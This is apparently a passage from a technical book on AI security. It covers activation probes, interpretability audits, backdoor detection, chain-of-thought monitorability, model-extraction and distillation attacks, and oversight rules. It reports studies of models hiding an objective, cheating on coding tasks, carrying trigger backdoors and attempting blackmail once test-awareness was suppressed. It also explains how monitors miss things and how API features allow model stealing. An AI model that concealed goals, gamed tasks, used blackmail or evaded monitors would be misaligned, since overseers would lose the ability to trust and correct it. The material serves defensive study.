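An investigator has to look at a model's activations to check its stated reasons against its computation. This would be one way to follow the recommendation in ETSI's baseline standard that developers and operators monitor internal states, to deal with security threats or for "future security analytics".

The standard does not define "internal states", so an operator could claim to follow the recommendation by tracking a server's memory use, which ordinary monitoring already covers. Recording every activation would be impractical. If the hospital's summarising model has 32 layers of 4,096 activations, like the model described earlier, each token produces a quarter of a megabyte. At 2,000 letters a day of 2,000 tokens each, the hospital would have to store about a terabyte a day, all of it derived from patient records. A practical monitor therefore has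 to reduce the activations to a few useful numbers while the model runs. Only whoever runs the model can do this, because a hospital that rents one through a provider's interface never receives the activations.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Suppose a provider wants to know when somebody asks its model for help with a cyberattack. Engineers first run the model on several thousand requests and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. They label each request 1 if it asks for an attack and 0 if it is harmless. Then they look for a list of weights $w$, one for each activation, and a constant $b$, so that

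$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for everything else. Here $x$ is the list of activations. The model's own weights stay fixed during this step.

With only two activations, the result might be $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -3$. A request that produces the activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.98. A request that produces (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.05.

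The engineers also set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, using examples they did not use to fit the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) counts a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because almost all traffic is harmless. When the model is in use, the probe reads activations that the model computes anyway. If the score passes the threshold, the service can stop the answer or send the exchange to a more careful check.

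A probe scores every token, and its users must choose how to combine the scores. Averaging works badly for long prompts. If a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −3 each and 50 tokens about an attack that score 10 each, the average is about −2.999, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest score would catch the attack, but a single high-scoring token among the 900,000 harmless ones would then be enough to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and taking the highest of those averages.

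Labels cause a related problem in training, because a label usually covers a whole exchange and the first half of a harmful exchange may be harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) smoothed the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so that training did not penalise it for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

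### Probes compared with a second model

The alternative is to have another language model read the text, which could double the provider's costs if that model is as capable as the first. A probe that reads all 32 layers of the hospital's model needs 2 × 32 × 4,096, or about 262,000, operations per token. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, a second model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 30,000 times as many.

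Kramár and colleagues compared several probes with language models that read and judged the requests. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

| Test inputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | Probe with averages over ten tokens | Probe with one overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
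| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless very long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Newly disguised requests | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Neither probe was trained on very long or disguised prompts. The better design handled long prompts but missed more than two-fifths of the disguised requests. It also missed a quarter of the conversations that gradually turned harmful, even though its training data included such conversations. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce 70,000 false alarms in 10 million ordinary requests.

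Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a lower overall error than any of the probes, so the results do not support the paper's statement that one probe outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere the paper calls the performance "comparable", which is fairer, and the margins of uncertainty are wide.

The most useful result comes from combining the two methods, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8 per cent of requests gave a lower error than either method alone, though the difference is again within the uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that traffic.

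Anthropic has published such a figure for its newer constitutional classifiers, the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent mentioned earlier. The classifiers' first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer of the model. For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it classified exchanges without blocking any. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a second classifier, or 550,000 out of 10 million exchanges.

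The original classifiers had a higher refusal rate, but the improvement did not come from the probe. A two-stage system that the same team built without a probe flagged only 0.036 per cent of production traffic. That system needed about eight times as much computation as the one with the probe, so the probe saved computing power. On its own, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

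Text classifiers tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The probe's judgements overlapped less with theirs, and pairing the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system and found one serious weakness. The shadow test did not measure how many real attacks the system missed.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

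A probe finds only the property that somebody labelled. An auditor who suspects an unidentified fault needs a way to list what the activations contain. Reading them one at a time does not work, because each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, called features, and the network learns both the directions and how to choose the amounts $f_1, \dots, f_m$, none of them negative. Training minimises

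$$\Big\| x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. For one token in a patient letter, perhaps 50 of 100,000 features would be active. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "drug doses".

With a learned dictionary of features, nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that the dictionary takes a lot of compute to train and that every feature needs interpreting. The interpretation can also be wrong. For example, a feature that an auditor calls "allergies" may respond to warnings of any kind.

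An attribution graph uses these features to explain one answer. It is a diagram showing the estimated contribution of each active feature to later features and to the output. If the hospital's model writes "5 mg", the graph might lead back to a feature for the dose in the letter. If it led back to a feature for the usual starting dose instead, the doctor would have good reason to check the figure. Because the links are estimates, the investigator should suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes.

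### An audit for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams audited a language model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The researchers taught the model that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe would see the added chocolate but not the objective behind it.

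Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send requests to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure does not show that access to internal states made the difference. A search through documents that describe the biases could reveal a great deal without analysis of activations. The exercise also involved only one model and one unsuccessful team. It does suggest that an auditor with only a customer's access can miss a fault that better-equipped auditors find. A hospital that tests a rented model has only that access.

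### Words that an activation makes likely

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, have since proposed a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make a model produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would shift the final layer at that position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

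$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ instead of passing it through the remaining layers, then apply the model's usual last step to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that a person can read. The averaging is meant to show what an activation generally does, rather than its role in one particular prompt.

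In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and the pain was gone. When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the list in the middle of the user's sentence contained "safe" and "maximum". When the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the list contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The model had not yet written anything, so a log of its outputs would have been empty.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 audit. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on every kind of prompt, including a question asking for 17 times 23, but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. The two words appeared alongside ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who did not know the objective could easily have overlooked them.

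A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers gave it an ordinary request to write code that checks credit-card numbers, the list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But such words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read rather than what it was about to do.

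The lens may be most valuable for checking other tests, since some models recognise when they are being evaluated. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, behaviour that the original answers had not shown.

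The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Some of its lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can do routine processing that never appears in the lists, so a harmful behavior that training has reinforced often enough might not appear either. The researchers do not claim that monitoring these words would be sufficient.

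### Looking for backdoors in activations

Ideally, an auditor could find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. If the developer still has the training data, the auditor can compare the model's activations on examples that lead to the same output. Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed this for image classifiers in 2018. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The classifier gives these pictures the same label as real speed limit signs, but for a different reason, so their activations often form a separate group. The method needs the poisoned examples, so a hospital that has only downloaded the model cannot use it.

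Another approach is to detect when a backdoor becomes active. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. They fitted a probe by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger. In randomly chosen pairs of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

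In principle, the hospital could run such a probe on every letter and be alerted the first time an unknown trigger appeared. But Anthropic's researchers planted these backdoors themselves and warned that artificial ones may be unusually easy to detect. A probe for danger might also miss something as mundane as a penicillin allergy left out of a letter.

### The reasoning text before an answer

Many current models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. A second model can monitor this text without access to the first model's weights or activations. The chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model computes each new token partly from the text it has already written. On a long problem, the text holds intermediate results that the model needs later.

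A model's reasoning text may not reflect the whole computation. The model runs through all its layers to produce each token, and it can complete easy steps there without writing them down. The text can also omit a factor that influenced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a deliberate change to the task shifted the model's answers, while the reasoning text gave grounds that looked independent of the change. In one test, the change was apparently a patient's opinion added to a health question.

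OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model can tell from the available record what the first one did, for example whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score multiplies the share of cases with such behaviour that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72, while a monitor that flags every case scores zero.

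When the monitor saw only the reasoning text, Astra scored lower than Sol at most text lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter texts that omit or weaken the evidence, including some that are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but it remained in two of the tests. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions and final answers, but generally did worse when it saw everything. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which may find text like its own easier to read, so the comparison could overstate the decline somewhat. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions.

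Monitors of activations and of reasoning text can both fail against a determined adversary, so neither should be the only safeguard.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers several times and can do more computation before writing a token. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take this design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, which makes methods based on activations more important.

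### What is ready for use

Probes are ready for production as a first filter if the developer can define the harm, has thousands of examples of it and follows up alarms with a more careful check. They also fit into a sealed environment, since a probe for the hospital's model has only about 131,000 weights and can run as part of the approved program. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the developer has to retest the probe on every new version.

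OpenAI already monitors reasoning text as part of the checks on its internal use of Astra. The text became less informative within one model generation, so an operator should measure monitorability for each new model before relying on this monitoring.

Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens are better suited to audits before release, when specialists have time to follow up a suspicious feature by suppressing it and rerunning the model. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is sound. Detecting backdoors from activations is still at the research stage, because the best results come from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves.

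A provider that runs a probe on every request would meaningfully follow ETSI's recommendation. It could also keep the scores for later analysis. At two bytes per token, the scores for the hospital's letters would add 8 megabytes a day instead of a terabyte. The hospital's main worry is a missing allergy, and a program that compares each summary with the original letter would be simpler than a probe and would check for that error directly.

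## How answers and explanations can give a model away

Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or a close imitation, from its answers to queries. A competitor can do this to the hospital's summarising model by opening an account with the supplier, sending in letters and training its own model on the summaries. Encrypting the weights in memory does not prevent this, because the attacker uses the service just as a customer would and does not need the weight file.

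Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, but an extracted copy may only behave like it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does the job about as well as the original, while a high-fidelity copy gives the same output for every input, mistakes included. The hospital supplier's competitor would need only accuracy, but a fraudster who wants to know which payments a bank will hold needs fidelity. Even a copy with perfect fidelity can have a different weight file, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the model's outputs.

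### Solving for the weights of a small model

Extraction is easiest for a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. It uses the same formula as the linear probe described earlier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Anyone who receives an exact probability $p$ can calculate the score $w \cdot x + b$ that produced it. With $d$ inputs, the model has $d$ weights and one constant, and each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns. An attacker therefore needs $d+1$ suitable queries to solve for them.

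Suppose a bank's fraud classifier had only two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and the constant −3. The attacker sends three invented payments.

| Input | Probability returned | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | The constant is −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | The first weight is −1 + 3 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 | The second weight is −4 + 3 = −1 |

The inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would not be suitable because they lie on one line. Their outputs reveal the constant and the sum of the two weights, but not each weight.

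In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used queries to copy logistic regressions they had trained on a range of data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies classified every test input as the originals did. At Google's prices of the time, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs the model takes, so an attacker could copy a model for a few cents even if its owner had spent a fortune collecting millions of training records.

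Small neural networks took more work to copy. For one with 2,225 weights, the researchers used 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. They also extracted a less common kind of model, whose formula includes some of its training examples, and recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from the training data.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of these attacks, reports that solving such equations takes one to four queries per weight if the attacker knows the architecture. A language model with 7 billion weights would therefore require at least 7 billion queries. Carlini and colleagues add that the known methods for exact copying do not work on language models, partly because the input consists of tokens, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount to see how the output changes.

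### What an explanation adds

Now suppose the bank returns the gradient of the score as an explanation of each decision. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. The attacker sends the payment (1, 1) and receives the gradient (2, −1) and a probability of 0.119, which corresponds to a score of −2. The weighted inputs add up to 2 − 1 = 1, so the constant must be −3. One query has revealed the whole model, and one would also be enough for a model with 112 inputs.

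A bank is more likely to use SHAP than a plain gradient, but the attacker then needs only one more query, because in a linear model each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average. If the averages are 1 and 2, the payment (3, 4) gets the values 4 and −2, and the payment (4, 5) gets 6 and −3. Each input rose by 1 and the values changed by 2 and −1, which are the weights. The attacker can then calculate the averages, which describe the bank's typical payment.

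Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Suppose the bank holds payments with a positive score and tells a customer that it would have released her payment (4, 1) if the inputs had been (2.4, 1.8). If the boundary between held and released payments is a straight line, the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle. The customer therefore knows one point on the boundary and its direction, which are enough to draw the whole line, although the bank never gave her a probability. Real counterfactuals usually change only a few inputs so that customers can act on them, and each one reveals less.

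These tricks require a linear model, but explanations also make other models faster to extract. Carlini and colleagues credit Milli and colleagues (2019) with showing that an attacker who can compute gradients of a simple two-layer network can make a nearly identical copy of it. An attacker without gradients can estimate them by changing one input at a time, which takes many more queries. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used small numbers of counterfactual explanations to build close copies of models trained on real data.

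Explanations can also help someone work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it could harm the person in the record if, say, all the training examples came from an HIV clinic. Models tend to be more certain about examples they have trained on. For a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)w$, so its size shows how certain the model is even if the service hides $p$. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is about a twentieth of its size at 0.7. Reza Shokri and colleagues (2021) found that gradient-based explanations could leak significant information about membership in this way.

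### The last layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ordinary customer could also extract exact information from commercial language models, though only about a small part of each model.

A language model's last layer computes a score for each token from $h$ activations. The scores cannot all vary independently because there are far more tokens than activations. One small model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations. If a model computed three scores from two activations, an attacker might notice after a few prompts that the third score always equals the sum of the first two. The attacker can find $h$ by collecting lists of scores from different prompts and counting how many they have before every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. They can also recover the layer's weights from these lists, but with the columns mixed together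 in a way they cannot undo.

OpenAI's interface returned values for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, kept the same fifth token as a reference, and compared their values. They repeated this until they had a score for every token.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of copying the layer |
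|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had given permission for the tests, confirmed the sizes of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. It asked the researchers not to publish the sizes for the GPT-3.5 models, and they did not extract the layer from those models. In a model with 7 billion weights and the dimensions above, this layer would hold about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it.

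OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that two convenient settings, each harmless alone, can expose part of a model when a customer combines them.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

An attacker can get a capable language model without the original's weights by training another model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about competitors who distil someone else's model without permission.

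On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. OpenAI had made similar allegations to a US House committee earlier that month.

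Anthropic's next report, on 10 September, described much larger campaigns. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven companies: Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and the three from February. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese firms, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. The agencies alleged that they had systematically mined American models since 2024.

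The table gives Anthropic's figures as Infobae reports them, along with the average number of exchanges per account that they imply.

| Company | Total exchanges | Operation with a known number of accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | The whole campaign, over 3,500 accounts | About 470 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July | About 300,000 exchanges in 10 days, 5,380 accounts | About 6 |
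| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | None | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million, June to July | 770,609 exchanges in 10 days, 273 accounts | About 280 |

Several of these campaigns targeted explanations. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used this text to fine-tune its Qwen models. Moonshot and Zhipu allegedly collected reasoning text too. This text is useful because a student model can learn only one token from a multiple-choice answer such as "B", but if the answer comes with 500 tokens of working, the student can learn to produce each step.

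Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data, behaviour and reports from other companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that it still stood out because its prompts were so numerous, repetitive and focused on a few abilities. In Alibaba's case, all the accounts used the same fixed instruction, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single operation.

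The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked the three firms named in February for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports no reply. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported an earlier version of the accusation in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that critics also accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. Such training may make their complaint hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns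 took place.

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the volume of exchanges is strong evidence of the companies' effort, but only weak evidence of how much capability the campaigns transferred. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, but any training took place on other companies' computers. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation. Measuring the effect on one model would require training it twice, with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do. Anthropic also has a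 stake in the matter, since it used the February findings to argue for American export controls on chips.

### Does explaining a model weaken its protection?

The case against explanations rests on four premises:

1. A faithful explanation depends on the model's weights.
2. It therefore gives its recipient more information about them than the answer alone.
3. Recipients can combine enough explanations into a copy.
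4. A copy harms the model's owner.

A faithful explanation depends on the model's weights. Guided backpropagation drew almost the same heatmap for a random network as for a trained one, so an attacker would learn very little from it, but it would be just as useless to a customer who wants to know why the model made its decision.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what the service already returns. If a bank returns exact probabilities, an attacker can solve for the parameters of its logistic regression without any explanation, and a gradient only reduces the number of queries needed from 113 to one. If the bank returns only "held" or "released", numerical explanations help far more. Attackers can combine these explanations into an exact copy of a linear model or a small network, but they can only imitate a large language model, and it is uncertain how closely. The premise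 that copying a model harms its owner does not hold for openly released weights.

The argument therefore holds when the model's secrecy matters and anyone can request unlimited exact numerical explanations. It does not apply to most of what ETSI requires in a static explanation. For example, a rival would not learn any of the model's weights by reading that the bank trained its classifier on card payments since 2023 and that the head of card payments is liable for it.

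In reply, ETSI cites a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. ETSI extends this to AI and argues that an open system can still be secure, because its designers can protect its secrets while disclosing the rest.

This is good advice about a model's design. A developer who relies on attackers not knowing the architecture has a weak defence, as the $1 measurement of ada's last layer showed. But the analogy with cryptography fails if the weights are treated as the key. Cryptographers design a cipher so that even millions of encrypted messages give no practical help in finding the key, and the user can replace a leaked key in a moment. A model's answers must depend on its weights to be useful to the customer, and new weights may cost millions. A model would be worthless if its answers revealed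 nothing about its behaviour, and that behaviour is what a distiller wants to copy, so even perfectly hidden weights would not prevent distillation.

When a bank retrains its fraud classifier every month, a fraudster's copy goes out of date. This is a little like changing a key, except that the new classifier will resemble the old one, while a new key is unrelated to the key it replaces.

The principle works better for integrity, because a signature reveals tampering even when the model is fully public, as long as the maker's signing key stays secret. On confidentiality, ETSI wants developers to have assurance that transparency will not make a model easy to extract, but admits that methods for this "are still under study and development".

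### Slowing extraction down, and proving it afterwards

Rate limits are the most obvious countermeasure, but they cannot protect a small model, because no bank could refuse a business customer 113 queries. For the campaigns of 2026, every average in the table above would have fallen within a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account per day. Moonshot's accounts averaged six exchanges a day in the operation where the number is known, fewer than many ordinary users. A limit still raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, so it is most useful when fraudulent accounts are hard to open.

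Making outputs less precise also gives little protection. If the bank rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the three payments in the first example return 0.05, 0.27 and 0.02, from which the attacker calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.95 and a constant of −2.94. If the bank returns only "held" or "released", the attacker can take one payment of each kind and repeatedly halve the gap between them by testing the midpoint. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance between the two payments, so finding enough points for a linear model with 112 inputs takes about 2,240 queries. That is about 20 times as many as with exact probabilities, but still few enough to be practical.

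Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where their attack took more queries when the model returned less information. With the values for the top five tokens, they needed a quarter of a query per token score. Without any such values, their best method needed 3.7 queries per score and was still fairly precise. Preventing customers from raising token scores would have stopped the attack, but some customers use this feature for legitimate purposes, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Another defence is to add small random values that make the last layer look wider than it is, so that the attacker measures the wrong size.

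The provider of a language model can make the model's output coarser by hiding the reasoning text or showing only a summary. Honest customers then lose text they could use to monitor the model, though the provider can still keep the full text for its own monitor. Infobae reports that Moonshot got around protections of this kind by replaying material between sessions.

Anthropic found the campaigns through account analysis, which looks for patterns across many users. This method needs access to the traffic, so in a sealed environment the monitor would have to run inside. It can also flag the wrong people, because a university that tests a model on 50,000 questions with one fixed prompt looks a lot like a distiller. Alibaba's shared instruction was an easy clue, and now that Anthropic has described it, the next attacker will presumably vary the wording. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers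 can often evade published methods for detecting extraction. Detection can still be worthwhile. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too hard to get past and continued its campaign against the older Opus 4.6.

Watermarks may help to prove that a model was copied, though they do not prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and if a rival's model gives the same answers, it probably learned them from the original. A related technique, fingerprinting, uses quirks the model already has.

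Adding a watermark may weaken a model's other defences, or those defences may weaken the watermark. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of defences on a small image classifier and counted a conflict when at least one measure of performance worsened by more than a set threshold. Eight of 15 pairs conflicted, including watermarking with adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them. Earlier research had found that this training usually suppresses the watermark. Fingerprinting also conflicted with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's data and is therefore a natural defence against membership inference.

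Explanations were more compatible with other defences. Sharma and colleagues found no conflict between them and watermarking, fingerprinting or differential privacy, although adversarial training made the explanations less accurate. The order in which defences are applied can also matter. When adversarial training came last, removing suspicious examples from the training data before adding the watermark worked better than removing them afterwards, perhaps because cleaning can wrongly flag the watermark's unusual examples as poisoned. These results come from one small network and one standard image dataset, and the study did not test extraction, rate limits or leakage through explanations. An owner should therefore test its own combination of defences rather than rely on the study's list of compatible pairs.

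### Fuller explanations for assessors

An owner can also give some people more detail than others. ETSI expects systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to be fully open "at least to the assessors", which leaves room to tell the public less.

| Recipient | Explanation of a held payment | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The three main reasons, in words | A little about the order of the factors |
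| Bank employee | The score and all Shapley values | The weights, if the model is linear and the employee collects enough cases |
| Assessor | Weights, training data, gradients and any test they choose | Everything |

A model with 20 inputs can produce 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different ordered lists of three reasons, so each list carries at most 13 bits of information. Twenty exact 32-bit numbers carry up to 640 bits. A fraudster with hundreds of accounts could still collect many lists, but only by making hundreds of payments that the bank holds, which would be conspicuous.

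The customer has to trust that her three reasons match the full explanation, but the assessor can check. However, the model could then leak through the assessor, as LLaMA did through approved researchers. The bank can reduce this risk by having assessors work on its own computers, where they can run any test and take away results but not weights. It should also log their queries like anyone else's, because an assessor who can request unlimited gradients could reconstruct the model without copying its weights.

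## Supervision: who decides, from design to retirement

An assessor who finds a backdoor in the bank's fraud classifier usually has no authority to switch the model off. Someone at the bank has to decide whether to keep using, restrict or withdraw it. Supervision means giving people, rules and automated checks the authority to approve, restrict, stop or roll back a model.

Monitoring supplies information for these decisions. If a dashboard shows that the hospital's summaries have stopped mentioning doses, but nobody on duty has the authority to switch the model off, the hospital is monitoring the model but not supervising it. An audit compares a model with set criteria and ends in a report, which its readers can act on or ignore. Supervised learning is an unrelated term for training a model on examples labelled with the correct answers, such as payments marked "fraudulent" or "genuine".

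### What ETSI and the EU require

Principle 4 of EN 304 223 covers human responsibility, and four of its five provisions are only recommendations. For example, ETSI advises developers and operators to build in ways for people to oversee a system. The one requirement applies only to organisations that use human oversight as a risk control. They must design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight reduce the risk. A hospital that writes "a doctor checks every summary" in its risk analysis therefore needs something like a screen that shows each letter beside its summary. If the hospital does not list the doctor's check as a risk control, the requirement does not apply. The principle does not specify who may stop a model, although ETSI separately requires developers and operators to write and test a plan for managing incidents.

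The EU's AI Act is stricter, but its articles on oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (roughly, the developer) | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it |
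| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer (roughly, the operator) | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data while the system is in use, following a written plan |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

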